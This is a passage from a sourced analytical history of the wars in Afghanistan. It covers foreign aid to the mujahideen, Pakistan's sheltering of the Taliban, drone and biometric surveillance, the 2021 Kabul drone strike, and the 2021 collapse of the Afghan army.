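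American spending was small at first, at $20 million to $30 million a year in 1980–82 and about $50 million in 1983, according to MERIP's *The CIA in Afghanistan* (1986). By the middle of the decade, congressional committees had reportedly approved $470 million for a single year, according to *Arms for Rebels Siphoned Off*, a press clipping in the CIA's files. Coll puts the American total for the 1980s at more than $2 billion. If the Saudis matched all of it, the two governments together spent over $4 billion. Mohammed Yousaf, the ISI officer who ran the operation from 1983 to 1987, told Coll that 10,000 tons of arms and ammunition arrived in 1983 and 65,000 tons in 1987.

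Nobody knows how much of this reached the fighters. The CIA told Congress that about 20 percent went astray, and the National Security Agency estimated up to 30 percent. A State Department official in Pakistan thought it would be a miracle if half got through. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA when the programme began, would not have been surprised by 20 percent, but he left before most of the money was spent. The Inquirer found that only 11 of the 40 Oerlikon cannons the CIA bought in 1985 reached the guerrillas. Pakistani soldiers stole some weapons, and party leaders in Peshawar sold others to pay for villas and cars. But even if half of the 1987 shipments disappeared, the mujahideen would still have received more than three times as much as the CIA sent in all of 1983.

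Control of the weapons gave Pakistan great influence over the resistance. Western diplomats told the Inquirer that the ISI favoured the most radical and anti-Western parties. According to Coll, the ISI also sent as many as 11 teams at a time across the border with the mujahideen to supervise attacks on airports, fuel depots and bridges.

About three million Afghan refugees lived in Pakistan, and their camps helped sustain the war against the Soviets. Pakistan made refugees register with one of the seven resistance parties to get rations, which gave the parties power over families who might otherwise have ignored them. A man could leave his wife and children in a camp while he fought, and the Soviet army could not punish them. Foreign donors paid for much of the food, so fighters no longer had to go home to feed their families. Many boys from the camps went to religious schools nearby, and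 some of them joined the Taliban in the 1990s.

### The evidence that Pakistan helped the Taliban after 2001

When the Taliban lost Kandahar in December 2001, many of their leaders crossed into Pakistan. Their leadership council became known as the Quetta Shura, after the Pakistani city on the road to Kandahar. The Haqqani network, an allied group under the former mujahideen commander Jalaluddin Haqqani, was based in North Waziristan and fought mainly in south-eastern Afghanistan.

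Pakistan denied for years that it was sheltering the Taliban's leaders. But in March 2016 Sartaj Aziz, its foreign affairs adviser, told an audience in Washington that the leaders and their families were in Pakistan and received medical care there. Two months later an American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in the Pakistani province of Balochistan.

It is harder to establish how much the Pakistani state did beyond letting them stay. The most detailed testimony is in *The Sun in the Sky* (Waldman 2010). Between February and May 2010, Matt Waldman, a fellow at Harvard, interviewed nine insurgent commanders and a senior Taliban intermediary in or near Kabul and Kandahar, none of whom told their comrades about the interviews. An Afghan assistant interviewed six more insurgents, and Waldman also met ten former senior Taliban officials.

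Almost all the Taliban commanders believed the ISI had people on the Quetta Shura. A former deputy minister said three to seven ISI officials attended its meetings as observers. One commander said each of his fighters got about $120 a month, which he thought came from the Pakistani government. Another estimated that 80 percent of the 280 fighters in his district had trained in Pakistan.

The Haqqani commanders described even closer ties. One of the most senior, who led about 1,000 men, spent two weeks of every three in Pakistan. Each month he received 60 to 80 boxes of rifle ammunition, some grenades and bombs, and $6,000 to $12,000 for expenses. Another said he and other former fighters had ordinary jobs in Pakistan in 2003–04 when Pakistani officers urged them to start fighting again and offered them money and weapons.

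An insurgency like this was cheap. Waldman's figures of 35,000 fighters at $150 a month imply a payroll of about $63 million a year. Congress's 2010 appropriations for Afghan reconstruction averaged that much every day and a half.

Waldman warns that he could not verify what the insurgents told him. They had a motive to blame the ISI for burning schools and killing elders, and they often identified its officers only by their manner and appearance. One Haqqani commander believed the Americans were paying his wages through the Pakistani army, which Waldman does not find credible. Many of the Afghans he met said the ISI controlled the Taliban. He thinks this is probably an exaggeration, since the Taliban defied Pakistan when in power by refusing to recognise the Durand Line.

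His most sensational claim, which came from a single Taliban source, was that President Asif Ali Zardari had visited about 50 captured Taliban and promised to support them after their release. Zardari denied it (Lucas, *Afghanistan Special*, 2010). Pakistan called the whole study "baseless" and "naive", according to a Times article reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *ISI "Directly" Funding Taliban?* (2010).

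The claim about Zardari is weak, but the evidence of pay, training and supplies is much stronger. The commanders came from different districts and gave similar accounts in separate interviews. In a joint assessment in June 2006, American, NATO and Afghan intelligence officers had also concluded that the insurgency "cannot survive without its sanctuary in Pakistan". They reported that the ISI paid many fighters and pressured others to fight.

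The ISI could also punish Taliban leaders who acted on their own. In February 2010 it arrested Mullah Baradar and at least seven others. Baradar was the Taliban's military commander and had been in contact with the Afghan government. Within days the ISI released two of the prisoners, including the more hardline Qayyum Zakir, who took over Baradar's command. Waldman thinks the arrests were a warning that nobody should negotiate without the ISI. Pakistan freed Baradar in October 2018, when the United States wanted him for peace talks, and he signed the Doha agreement for the Taliban.

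### Pakistan's fear of India

Most of the people Waldman interviewed attributed Pakistan's policy to its rivalry with India. With India already on their eastern border, Pakistani generals did not want a pro-Indian government on their western one. India had close relations with Karzai, four regional consulates and a large aid programme in Afghanistan. Obama's announcement that American troops would start to leave in July 2011 gave Pakistan even more reason to keep its Afghan allies, because India might gain from a struggle for power after the Americans left.

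Pakistan's army mostly left the Afghan Taliban alone, although Pakistan helped the United States against al-Qaeda and fought the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), a separate movement that was attacking the Pakistani state. The Afghanistan War Commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025) takes the preliminary view that Pakistan's unwillingness to deny the Taliban refuge "enabled the insurgency in meaningful ways". In August 2026 the commission still planned to interview more than a dozen Pakistani officials and officers, after the war with Iran delayed its meetings.

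### Why neither Moscow nor Washington closed the refuge

The border is about 2,600 kilometres long, and Waldman counts more than 300 informal crossings. The Soviet Union assigned 50,000 soldiers to closing it. Spread evenly, they would have come to only 19 per kilometre, including those off duty or moving supplies. Pakistan began building a fence in 2017 and had nearly finished it by early 2022, but it still complains of militants attacking from Afghanistan.

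Soviet and Afghan aircraft sometimes bombed the Pakistani side of the border, and agents of Khad, the Afghan secret police, planted bombs in Pakistani cities. An invasion of Pakistan would have been far more dangerous, because the Soviet 40th Army was already too small to hold Afghanistan, and Pakistan was an American ally with more than 80 million people.

The Americans also wanted to keep the war inside Afghanistan. When the ISI began sending Afghans to raid targets in the Soviet Union, the Reagan administration refused to give it detailed satellite photographs of military sites there. Coll reports that CIA lawyers debated whether it was legal to blow up the Soviet side of a border bridge.

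After 2001 Pakistan was nuclear-armed and officially an American ally, and much of the American army's supplies passed through it. In September 2008 American commandos raided a village in South Waziristan. Pakistan protested strongly, and the Americans held back from further ground raids until the one that killed bin Laden in 2011. Drones often struck the tribal areas but almost never Balochistan, where the Taliban's leaders lived.

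### Supplying an army through the enemy's refuge

Most American supplies for Afghanistan came by ship to Karachi, Pakistan's main port. Trucks then carried them either through the Khyber Pass to Kabul or through Quetta to Kandahar. The Taliban's leadership council, the Quetta Shura, was named after Quetta. In 2008 roughly three-quarters of the coalition's supplies crossed Pakistan by road.

One of the commanders Waldman interviewed had studied at a religious school in Karachi, where he saw American military vehicles coming off ships. He asked his superiors why they did not attack the vehicles there, since rockets were easy to get in Pakistan. They told him to attack them in Afghanistan but did not explain why. Pakistan was earning money from the American war effort, and the United States gave it about $33 billion in aid and reimbursements between 2002 and 2018.

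From 2009 the United States developed a northern route to reduce its dependence on Pakistan. Trains carried goods from Baltic ports through Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan to the Afghan border. Trucks then took many of the goods through the Salang tunnel, as in the Soviet war. The countries along the way generally allowed only non-lethal cargo, so weapons and ammunition mostly had to come by air.

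On 26 November 2011 American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two border posts. Pakistan closed both roads to NATO supplies for just over seven months. According to Pentagon figures from January 2012, shipping by the northern route cost $104 million a month, compared with $17 million for the same cargo through Pakistan. In June the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, told senators that the closure was costing about $100 million a month. Pakistan reopened the roads in July after the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said she was sorry for the soldiers' deaths. It had asked for a much higher fee per truck but dropped the demand.

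The closure did not stop the war, and at about $100 million a month it added only around 1 percent to U.S. spending in Afghanistan. Washington could therefore have put more pressure on Pakistan than it did, at least for a while. But the northern route made the United States dependent on Russia, which ended the transit arrangement in 2015 after they fell out over Ukraine. A permanent break with Pakistan would also have endangered the air routes over its territory, which had no easy substitute.

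### Pakistan accuses the Taliban, 2021–2026

Pakistan expected a friendly neighbour when the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. It now accuses them of sheltering the TTP, which they deny. Some of the American weapons left in Afghanistan have reached the TTP, according to UN monitors and a Washington Post investigation cited in Dawn's *Equipment, weapons left behind by US in Afghanistan* (2025).

Heavy fighting broke out on the border in October 2025, and Pakistan bombed Afghanistan that month and repeatedly in 2026. It struck in early June 2026 after attacks on security posts in North Waziristan and Bannu (The Pioneer, *Pakistan confirms Air Strikes on alleged TTP hideouts in Afghanistan*, 2026). It struck again at the end of June after an attack in Karachi (Hürriyet Daily News, *Pakistan carries out deadly airstrikes in eastern Afghanistan*), and in September after two deadly attacks on Pakistani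 forces (Associated Press, *Pakistan says airstrikes target militant hideouts in Afghanistan, killing 28*, 2026). The Taliban said another round of strikes, in Kunar and Helmand, killed nine civilians (PressTV, *Taliban say Pakistani airstrikes in Afghanistan kill 9 civilians*, 2026).

| Strikes in 2026 | Militants killed, according to Pakistan | Deaths, according to the Taliban | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
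| 9–10 June | 26 | 13 civilians, 11 of them children | The Pioneer |
| 28–29 June | 25 | 36 civilians | Hürriyet Daily News |
| 21 September | 28 | 3 people | Associated Press |
| 1 October | 22 | 9 women and children | PressTV |

Pakistan's figures for these four rounds add up to 101 militants, and the Taliban's to 61 people, nearly all civilians. Both governments have reasons to distort the numbers, but both could be partly right, since the same bomb can kill militants and civilians.

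The strikes have not stopped attacks in Pakistan, which cited new ones as its reason for bombing again. There might have been more attacks without the strikes, but Pakistan has not got what it wanted from Kabul either. Talks in four countries, mediated by Qatar, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and China, had produced no concrete result by late August 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Afghanistan (2026). Khaama Press' *Taliban Says Pakistan Rejects Dialogue* (2026) reports that at the end of October the Taliban's spokesman accused Pakistan of rejecting dialogue. Pakistan then welcomed an American offer to mediate but insisted that the Taliban commit to acting against militants, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan welcomes US mediation, urges Afghan Taliban to address security concerns* (2026).

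Pakistan's pressure on the Taliban may be starting to work. Kamran Yousaf reported on 23 November that Kabul was likely to take steps to address Pakistan's concerns (*Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure*, 2026). But Pakistani newspapers are not neutral here, and a promise from Kabul might not change much on the border. A day later, the former Pakistani envoy Mansoor Ahmad Khan was still arguing for talks and joint security work (Ariana News, *Former Pakistani envoy urges Islamabad to pursue dialogue with Afghanistan*, 2026).

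Pakistan has also kept the border closed to trade since October 2025. Khattak's *Families Torn Apart, Trade At A Standstill* reports that the closure has left tens of thousands of people on both sides without work. Pakistani exporters, including pharmaceutical manufacturers, are also losing money, according to Ariana News' *Pakistan exporters suffer billions in losses as Afghanistan trade halt continues* (2026).

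Pakistan has been freer to bomb Afghanistan than the United States was to bomb Pakistan, because the Taliban have no real air force or nuclear weapons and the Pakistani army does not need Afghan roads for its supplies. Yet more than a year of force and economic pressure has not closed the refuge in Afghanistan. This makes it less likely that Washington could have forced Pakistan to expel the Taliban just by being tougher.

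### Was refuge or misrule more important?

Many Afghan officials blamed Pakistan for the Taliban insurgency. One minister told Waldman that the insurgency could not have grown so large unless the ISI controlled the Taliban. There is good evidence that refuge and outside supply mattered a great deal, though blaming Pakistan was also convenient for a government whose own police and courts were driving people towards the Taliban.

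Abdur Rahman crushed repeated revolts when no neighbouring state was arming the rebels. Massoud, supplied from Pakistan, survived in the Panjshir valley for years against the Soviets, but in September 2021 the Taliban took the valley within weeks from opponents who had no foreign army or arms supply behind them. The American surge could not destroy a Taliban leadership that lived in Pakistan.

Refuge does not explain why people began to rebel. The Afghan communists provoked revolts in most regions in 1978 and 1979, before the large foreign arms shipments began. After 2001, strongmen such as Sherzai turned people against the government. The Taliban also grew strong around Kunduz, in the far north, where fighters could not easily cross into Pakistan after an attack. Waldman, who makes the strongest case against the ISI, still thinks the Taliban had powerful motives of their own.

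Refuge in Pakistan was not enough to win a war. After the Soviet army left, the mujahideen kept their bases there and continued to receive American and Saudi weapons, yet Najibullah held Kabul for three years while Moscow supplied him.

The timing of the Taliban's return fits both explanations. Their leaders had been in Pakistan since 2001, but the insurgency became serious only around 2005. During those years, Afghan strongmen were making enemies, and by several accounts the ISI was running training camps and recruiting former fighters.

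Misrule probably explains most of the Taliban's support inside Afghanistan, but the Americans could not eliminate the Taliban because the movement had refuge in Pakistan. If the government in Kabul had been better, Pakistan could still have kept a smaller war going for years, but the Taliban would have found it much harder to take over the country. The United States also had more power to reduce misrule than to change Pakistani policy, since it had armed and paid many of the Afghans responsible.

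## Drones, biometrics and surveillance in the American war

American soldiers could watch and record Afghans in ways no earlier invader could. By 2010 they could observe a house from the air for days, follow a mobile phone from village to village and check a stranger's fingerprints against a large database. These tools helped them find and kill many insurgents but also contributed to deadly mistakes. The Afghan government still lost ground for most of the war's last decade.

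### What each system could detect

The United States flew armed Predator drones over Afghanistan from October 2001 and the larger Reaper from 2007. Pilots usually controlled them by satellite from bases in the United States. A Reaper could circle for more than half a day with missiles on board. Its cameras showed where people were and how they moved, by day and night, but not who they were, what they were saying or what they had put in the boot of a car. When a crew zoomed in for detail, it lost sight of the surroundings.

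Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), describe other limits on drones. Clouds blocked their view, so bin Laden once advised his men not to leave their safe houses on clear days. There were also never enough drones, and some were unarmed. When the crew of an unarmed drone found a target, they had to call another aircraft and might lose him before it arrived.

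The Americans also flew helium balloons, the larger ones about 35 metres long, on cables over bases and some towns. A balloon's camera could watch the same road for weeks and record anyone who dug beside it. But the camera covered only the area around the base, hills and walls hid part of that area, and the crew had to bring the balloon down in high winds. Everyone below could see the balloon, which probably deterred some bomb-layers and led others to work where the camera couldn't see them.

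Aircraft tracked phones with equipment that imitated a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connected to it and revealed their location. The equipment located a SIM card, which was not always with the person the Americans wanted. Taliban commanders swapped cards or lent their phones to others, and from 2008 the Taliban forced phone companies in many areas to switch off their masts at night.

### Irises, fingerprints and faces

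Soldiers on patrol carried a handheld device, HIIDE, which photographed a person's face and irises and took fingerprints. It compared these with its stored records, and soldiers later uploaded new records to a central database in the United States. An American handbook told commanders that everyone living in their area should be "fully biometrically enrolled", according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022). The investigative reporter Annie Jacobsen found that the Pentagon aimed to cover 80 percent of the population. The database came to hold records on at least 2.5 million people from Afghanistan, roughly one Afghan in fifteen.

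The Afghan government set up a similar system in late 2009 to keep criminals and Taliban out of the army and police. It began collecting biometrics for a national identity card in 2010.

A scan could link a man to a fingerprint on a bomb or show that he was using a false name. In April 2011 about 475 prisoners escaped through a tunnel from the main prison in Kandahar. The New York Times reported that their biometric records helped soldiers and police recapture about 35 of them within days, at places such as checkpoints and border crossings. The records could not identify escapees who avoided being scanned.

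The device could not show whose side a person was on, because a man with no record might have helped the Taliban without being caught.

### How the Americans chose and struck a target

American special forces worked in a cycle they called find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse. Analysts picked out a suspected insurgent from phone records, captured papers, prisoners' statements or an informant's tip, and proposed him for a list of people to kill or capture. They then located him, often through his phone, and kept a drone overhead to learn his routine. A commander considered how sure the analysts were of the man's identity and who else was nearby, then decided whether to send soldiers or order a strike. Soldiers on a raid collected phones, papers and fingerprints, which gave the analysts new names. A missile usually destroyed such evidence, and the analysts often had to judge from the air who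 had died.

An early mistake in identifying a target could survive every later check. On 2 September 2010 American aircraft attacked an election convoy in Takhar, in the north-east, and killed ten people. The military said it had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban official in the province, but Amin was alive in Pakistan. Kate Clark, in a 2011 investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, found that the man the military had tracked was Zabet Amanullah, who lived openly in Kabul and was campaigning for a parliamentary candidate. Analysts had correctly located the phone they were following, but had wrongly concluded that Amanullah's name was an alias of Amin's.

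Some informants lied to get rid of their rivals, as Sherzai did in Kandahar. In August 2008 American and Afghan troops raided the village of Azizabad, in Herat province, looking for a Taliban commander, and an American gunship fired on the houses. The United Nations counted about 90 civilian dead, while the American military eventually accepted 33. An Afghan court later sentenced a local rival of the victims to death for giving the Americans false information. Better cameras might not have exposed the lie, because some of the men in Azizabad did carry guns as guards for a Western security company.

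Unplanned airstrikes put civilians in the most danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Airpower Kills Civilians* quotes a Human Rights Watch finding that airstrikes killing many civilians were almost always rapid responses to calls from troops under attack. A pilot answering such a call had minutes to find out who was in a building.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of the Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The Americans expected another attack within days, and their intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

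On the morning of 29 August, a team known as a strike cell picked out a car of that kind and had drones follow it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old who worked for an American food charity and had applied to move to the United States. He gave colleagues lifts, stopped at his office and loaded containers of water. The strike cell mistook his stops for a plotter's movements and the containers for explosives.

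Late that afternoon Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his family's house, and the cell's commander ordered the strike. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the strike cell in Qatar, while Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* places its commander in Kabul. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family. Seven of the ten dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to a list published by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021).

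The Pentagon at first said the strike had prevented an imminent attack, and Milley called it "righteous". Reporters visited the house and quickly found otherwise, and on 17 September the military admitted that it had killed only civilians.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the Kabul drone strike. His team interviewed 29 people and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of the law and recommended no punishments. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the strike cell missed video evidence of children at the house two minutes before the launch. Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but would not necessarily have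 stopped the strike.

Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes, since planners usually have more time when they do not believe an attack is imminent. That is reasonable, but the cell had eight hours of video and interpreted everything Ahmadi did based on its initial belief that he was a terrorist. More video of the same kind might only have made it more confident, so it needed someone whose job was to look for an innocent explanation.

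The Intercept (2021) concluded that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin", though the Kabul strike alone cannot show how often this is true. That strike happened in a capital full of journalists. Few remote villages received such attention, so the military probably recorded some similar mistakes as successes.

### Air strikes and later attacks in Afghanistan

The political scientist Jason Lyall studied nearly 23,000 air strikes and "shows of force", in which aircraft fly low without attacking, from 2006 to 2011. In *Bombing to Lose?* (2014), he compared bombed places with similar places that had not been bombed. Insurgents attacked more often in the bombed places for at least 90 days afterwards. Whether the strikes killed civilians made little difference. Lyall thinks the insurgents were protecting their reputation by showing local people that bombing had not beaten them.

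*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), by Condra, Felter and colleagues, found that violence rose after international forces killed or injured civilians. The researchers compared 4,077 civilian casualties with 24,937 reports of fighting between January 2009 and March 2010, and matched districts with similar recent violence and ethnic make-up to separate cause from effect. Insurgents caused over 86 percent of the casualties, but these had no clear effect on later attacks. A typical incident caused by international forces, with two civilians killed or hurt, led to about one more violent incident over the next six weeks in a district of 83,000 people. The effect lasted for months and appeared almost entirely in Pashtun areas. It did not spread to neighbouring districts, so the researchers think the cause was personal revenge, not anger at news of civilian deaths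 elsewhere.

The size of this effect is doubtful because the paper's introduction reports six additional incidents, while its abstract and conclusion report one. The same method showed no comparable effect in Iraq.

The two studies disagree about whether harm to civilians drove the later violence, but they measured different things. Lyall looked only at air operations, while Condra and colleagues looked at casualties of every kind. By their count, air strikes caused only about 6 percent of the casualties for which international forces were responsible, and artillery, shootings and road accidents each caused more. A parent whose child was killed by an army truck may well have reacted differently from a Taliban commander whose position was bombed. Both studies give reason to doubt that air operations reduced violence in a district.

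### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Studies of the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas are more favourable. The campaign began in 2004, peaked at about 120 strikes in 2010, and mainly targeted al-Qaeda, the Haqqani network and the TTP.

Johnston and Sarbahi compared the seven tribal districts week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. Since weather and aircraft shortages affected when strikes could happen, they treated the timing as partly random. Militants made 0.88 attacks per district in an average week and 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. The militants did not seem to move their attacks to nearby areas, but Johnston and Sarbahi found no firm evidence that the drop lasted beyond the week of the strike.

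Other researchers found longer-lasting effects. Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimate that the programme prevented 9 to 13 insurgent attacks a month, in an area that had suffered about 21 a month the year before. The missiles did too little damage to explain a fall this large, so Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear, which made insurgents move less, avoid their phones and stop trusting one another. Captured letters support this for al-Qaeda. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) reviewed its leaders' correspondence and found that the strikes lowered the quality of its personnel, cut its communications and drove it out of its refuge in Pakistan.

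Killing leaders may have had a different effect. Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism* describes a study by Anouk Rigterink of about 379 strikes, 137 of them aimed at a particular leader. Rigterink compared what groups did after a missile killed the leader with what they did after it missed, since whether it hit was largely a matter of luck. In three of the six months after a strike, groups made between 48 and 70 percent more attacks if the leader had been killed than if the missile had missed. New leaders apparently struggled to control their men. Johnston and Sarbahi found fewer attacks in the week a leader died, so a group might attack less at first and more later.

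Many critics argued that drone strikes helped militants recruit. Aqil Shah interviewed people in Pakistan and found no evidence of a significant effect on recruitment, according to a review by Butt (2019). Interviews might miss some recruits, but little firm evidence supports the claim that drones created more militants than they killed.

These results conflict with Lyall's less than they first appear to, because Johnston and Sarbahi counted attacks on civilians, while Lyall counted attacks on international troops. Taliban fighters in Helmand could answer an air strike by shooting at the nearest patrol, but the tribal areas had hardly any American soldiers to target. When Lyall looked at drone strikes alone, he found no clear effect on insurgent attacks in five of six tests.

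Mir, in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), attributes the campaign's success to drones, local partners and swift action on intelligence. Pakistan did not help against the Afghan Taliban's leaders, so the Americans could not expect the same results against their main enemy just by sending more drones.

### Why weakening a group did not give a government control

Al-Qaeda in Pakistan had perhaps a few hundred members, many of them foreigners with skills that were hard to replace. The Taliban had tens of thousands of fighters, mostly local men, and could keep fighting despite losing commanders every month. After a drone killed Akhtar Mansour in May 2016, the Taliban named Haibatullah Akhundzada leader within four days, and he still led them when they retook Kabul.

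A commander who fears drones may sleep in a different house every night, stop using his phone and hold fewer meetings. This makes it harder for him to organise a large attack, but he can still send two men to tax a farmer or threaten a teacher. To stop them, the government needs police in the village who will answer calls for help and will not rob the villagers themselves. Drones could not replace such police, and people who informed on the Taliban remained exposed to reprisals after the aircraft had gone.

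The United States bombed North Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal areas, with drones for about a decade, but militants still controlled much of it in 2014. Pakistan regained the area by sending in its army that June, in an offensive that drove nearly a million people from their homes. International Crisis Group's *Drones* (2013) had warned that the secrecy around the strikes drew attention away from how badly Pakistan governed the region.

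American aircraft released 7,423 bombs and missiles in Afghanistan in 2019, more than in any other year since at least 2006. The bombing helped keep the Taliban out of the large cities but did not win back the countryside.

### Raven Sentry

As American troops left, the army had fewer people to collect and study intelligence. In 2019 intelligence officers in Afghanistan began work on Raven Sentry, a machine-learning tool that warned of attacks on district and provincial centres. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff in Kabul, described it in the journal *Parameters* in 2024.

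The tool used mostly unclassified information, including weather data, religious and political dates, news and social media reports, commercial satellite images and records of past attacks. Some of those records went back to the Soviet war, because insurgents were still using some of the same places at the same times of year. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, there was little moonlight and it was not raining.

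By October 2020 Raven Sentry predicted attacks with about 70 percent accuracy. Spahr considers the tool about as accurate as human analysts, but much faster. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the tool missed, or how often simply predicting an attack in the most violent districts would have been right. The Taliban could also have changed their habits if they had learned which signs the tool relied on.

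A warning was useful only if someone could act on it, for example by sending aircraft or moving troops, and Afghan forces relied heavily on the Americans for aircraft. The withdrawal ended the project in August 2021, before anyone could test it for long.

### What happened to the biometric records

The Taliban captured some of the handheld scanners when they took over the country. American personnel told Human Rights Watch that each device could hold at least several thousand profiles, including those of Afghans who had worked for the United States. It is much less clear how many of the larger databases the Taliban could use.

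| System | What it held | What was known by March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| American handheld scanners | Several thousand profiles or more on each device | The Taliban captured some, and one former commander described their use |
| Army and police biometric system | Irises, fingerprints and photographs | Nobody outside knew whether the Taliban had access |
| Army and police payroll | Biometrics, addresses and relatives' names | Accounts conflicted, and the United States may have removed the servers |
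| Intelligence service payroll | Similar data on its staff | A former official said the Taliban had it, which Human Rights Watch could not verify |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses and cars | Judges believed the Taliban were using it |

The best evidence that the Taliban used the scanners is the account of a former military commander. In November 2021 the Taliban held him for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his eyes with a device he recognised from his American training. They told him they would kill him if the scan showed he had been in the military. It found no match, and they let him go. Journalists had reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters stopped buses, used scanners to identify members of the security forces and executed them.

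Other accounts are second-hand. Judges heard through an online group that fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a judge who was trying to renew his passport in Bamiyan. Another judge, who had worked on domestic violence cases, said the Taliban looked for her at her mother's home, an address recorded only in the Supreme Court's system. A Taliban brigade commander boasted in August 2021 that his unit was already searching the national databases, but he may have wanted to frighten people.

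Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between 15 August and 31 October 2021, but did not show that biometrics led the Taliban to them. Taliban fighters at checkpoints also had printed lists of names and photographs, and villagers usually knew which of their neighbours had served in the army. Context wrote in *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* (2022) that Human Rights Watch had "confirmed" Taliban control of several of these systems, which is a firmer claim than the original findings. Biometric Update was more careful in *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear*.

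The fear was reasonable and had started long before the government fell. A deputy commander had registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five judges had also hidden their profession. People who worked for the state did not trust it to keep their names from the Taliban, so its records were especially unreliable for some of the people it most needed to identify.

### What better sensing would have changed

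A reliable way of telling who was in a car would have saved Ahmadi's family and probably Amanullah. Better checks on informants would have kept American troops out of some local feuds. If Condra and colleagues are right, fewer civilian casualties would also have led to somewhat fewer attacks in Pashtun districts. Earlier warnings could have saved soldiers at isolated posts.

Enrolling 80 percent of Afghans would have made it harder for insurgents to hide among them. But someone would still have had to scan people in every valley and arrest those who matched a record. The Afghan police would have done most of this work, and some of them would have used it to extort money from villagers or settle scores.

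American officials already knew about some of the most damaging problems. They knew that the Taliban's leaders were living in Pakistan, and Karzai's aide Salehi was released from custody despite a recording of him asking for a bribe.

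## The collapse of the Afghan army and police in 2021

On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that all American troops and military contractors would leave Afghanistan by 11 September. Only about 2,500 troops remained. The Doha agreement had set a deadline of 1 May, and the Taliban were threatening to resume attacks on Americans if troops stayed longer. Biden went ahead with the withdrawal although the Taliban and the Afghan government were far from a peace deal. McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, had warned Pakistani officials in February that leaving early could bring down the Afghan government, which fell four months after Biden's announcement.

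### From the districts to Kabul

The government was losing ground long before Biden announced the US withdrawal. It fully controlled 217 of the country's 407 districts in November 2017 but only 129 by April 2021. The Taliban held the land around roughly 15 of the 34 provincial capitals.

SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) dates the first large surrenders to May. That month the Taliban overran six army bases in Baghlan, north of Kabul, and at least 200 soldiers surrendered. Another 26 outposts and bases in four other provinces surrendered after private talks. In June the Taliban took about 127 district centres, and the government retook only ten. On 16 June the Taliban surrounded and killed about two dozen commandos in the north-western province of Faryab, including Sohrab Azimi, one of the army's best-known officers.

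Many of these losses were in the north, where the Taliban had met their strongest resistance in the 1990s. Haibatullah Alizai, the last chief of the army, told SIGAR that he and his colleagues had expected Helmand to fall first and had sent reinforcements there.

On 2 July the Americans left Bagram, their largest base, late at night and shut off the electricity. Afghan officers said the new base commander found out two hours later, after looters had got in. The Pentagon replied that it had told senior Afghan officials.

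On 6 August, Zaranj, in the far south-west, became the first provincial capital to fall. Kunduz fell on the 8th, Herat and Kandahar by the 13th, and Mazar-i-Sharif on the 14th. On 15 August the Taliban reached the edge of Kabul, Ghani fled the country, and Taliban fighters entered his palace. They had taken 33 of the 34 provinces in ten days. Six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved by then. The seventh, in Helmand, fought on for two days until it received orders to stop.

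American troops held Kabul airport for another two weeks. By 30 August the United States had flown out or helped to evacuate about 124,000 people, despite the suicide bombing at the airport on the 26th.

### An army designed to fight like the American one

The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan republic's army, air force and police. In 2002 it planned a small, light army. As the Taliban recovered, the United States kept raising its target for the size of the forces, which reached 352,000 soldiers and police in 2009. To produce soldiers faster, it cut the army's basic training from 14 weeks to 10 in 2007. The police were in a worse state. In 2005 the American military counted 34,000 police officers as trained, but only 3,900 had taken the basic eight-week course.

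SIGAR argues that American advisers built a copy of their own army, which relies on air support, a complicated supply system and contractors. The Pentagon disputes this and says the result was a light infantry force with a capable air force, suited to fighting insurgents. The two descriptions are compatible, because Afghan infantry could do most of the fighting themselves, but by 2021 many depended on aircraft for ammunition, food and medical evacuation.

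American advisers also had a reason to keep flying, planning and moving supplies for the Afghans. The Americans were better at these tasks, and Washington wanted quick success on the battlefield so that its troops could go home. According to one senior official, Ghani understood only in the last months how much of this work the Americans did. When his generals told him they ran 95 percent of operations independently, he thought that included these tasks.

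### The loss of air power

American aircraft released 1,631 bombs and missiles in 2020, 78 percent fewer than in 2019. Almost half of them came in the two months before the Doha agreement, so the monthly rate after the agreement was nearly 90 percent lower than in 2019. Sami Sadat, who later commanded the corps in Helmand, exaggerated only slightly when he told SIGAR that 98 percent of the strikes stopped overnight.

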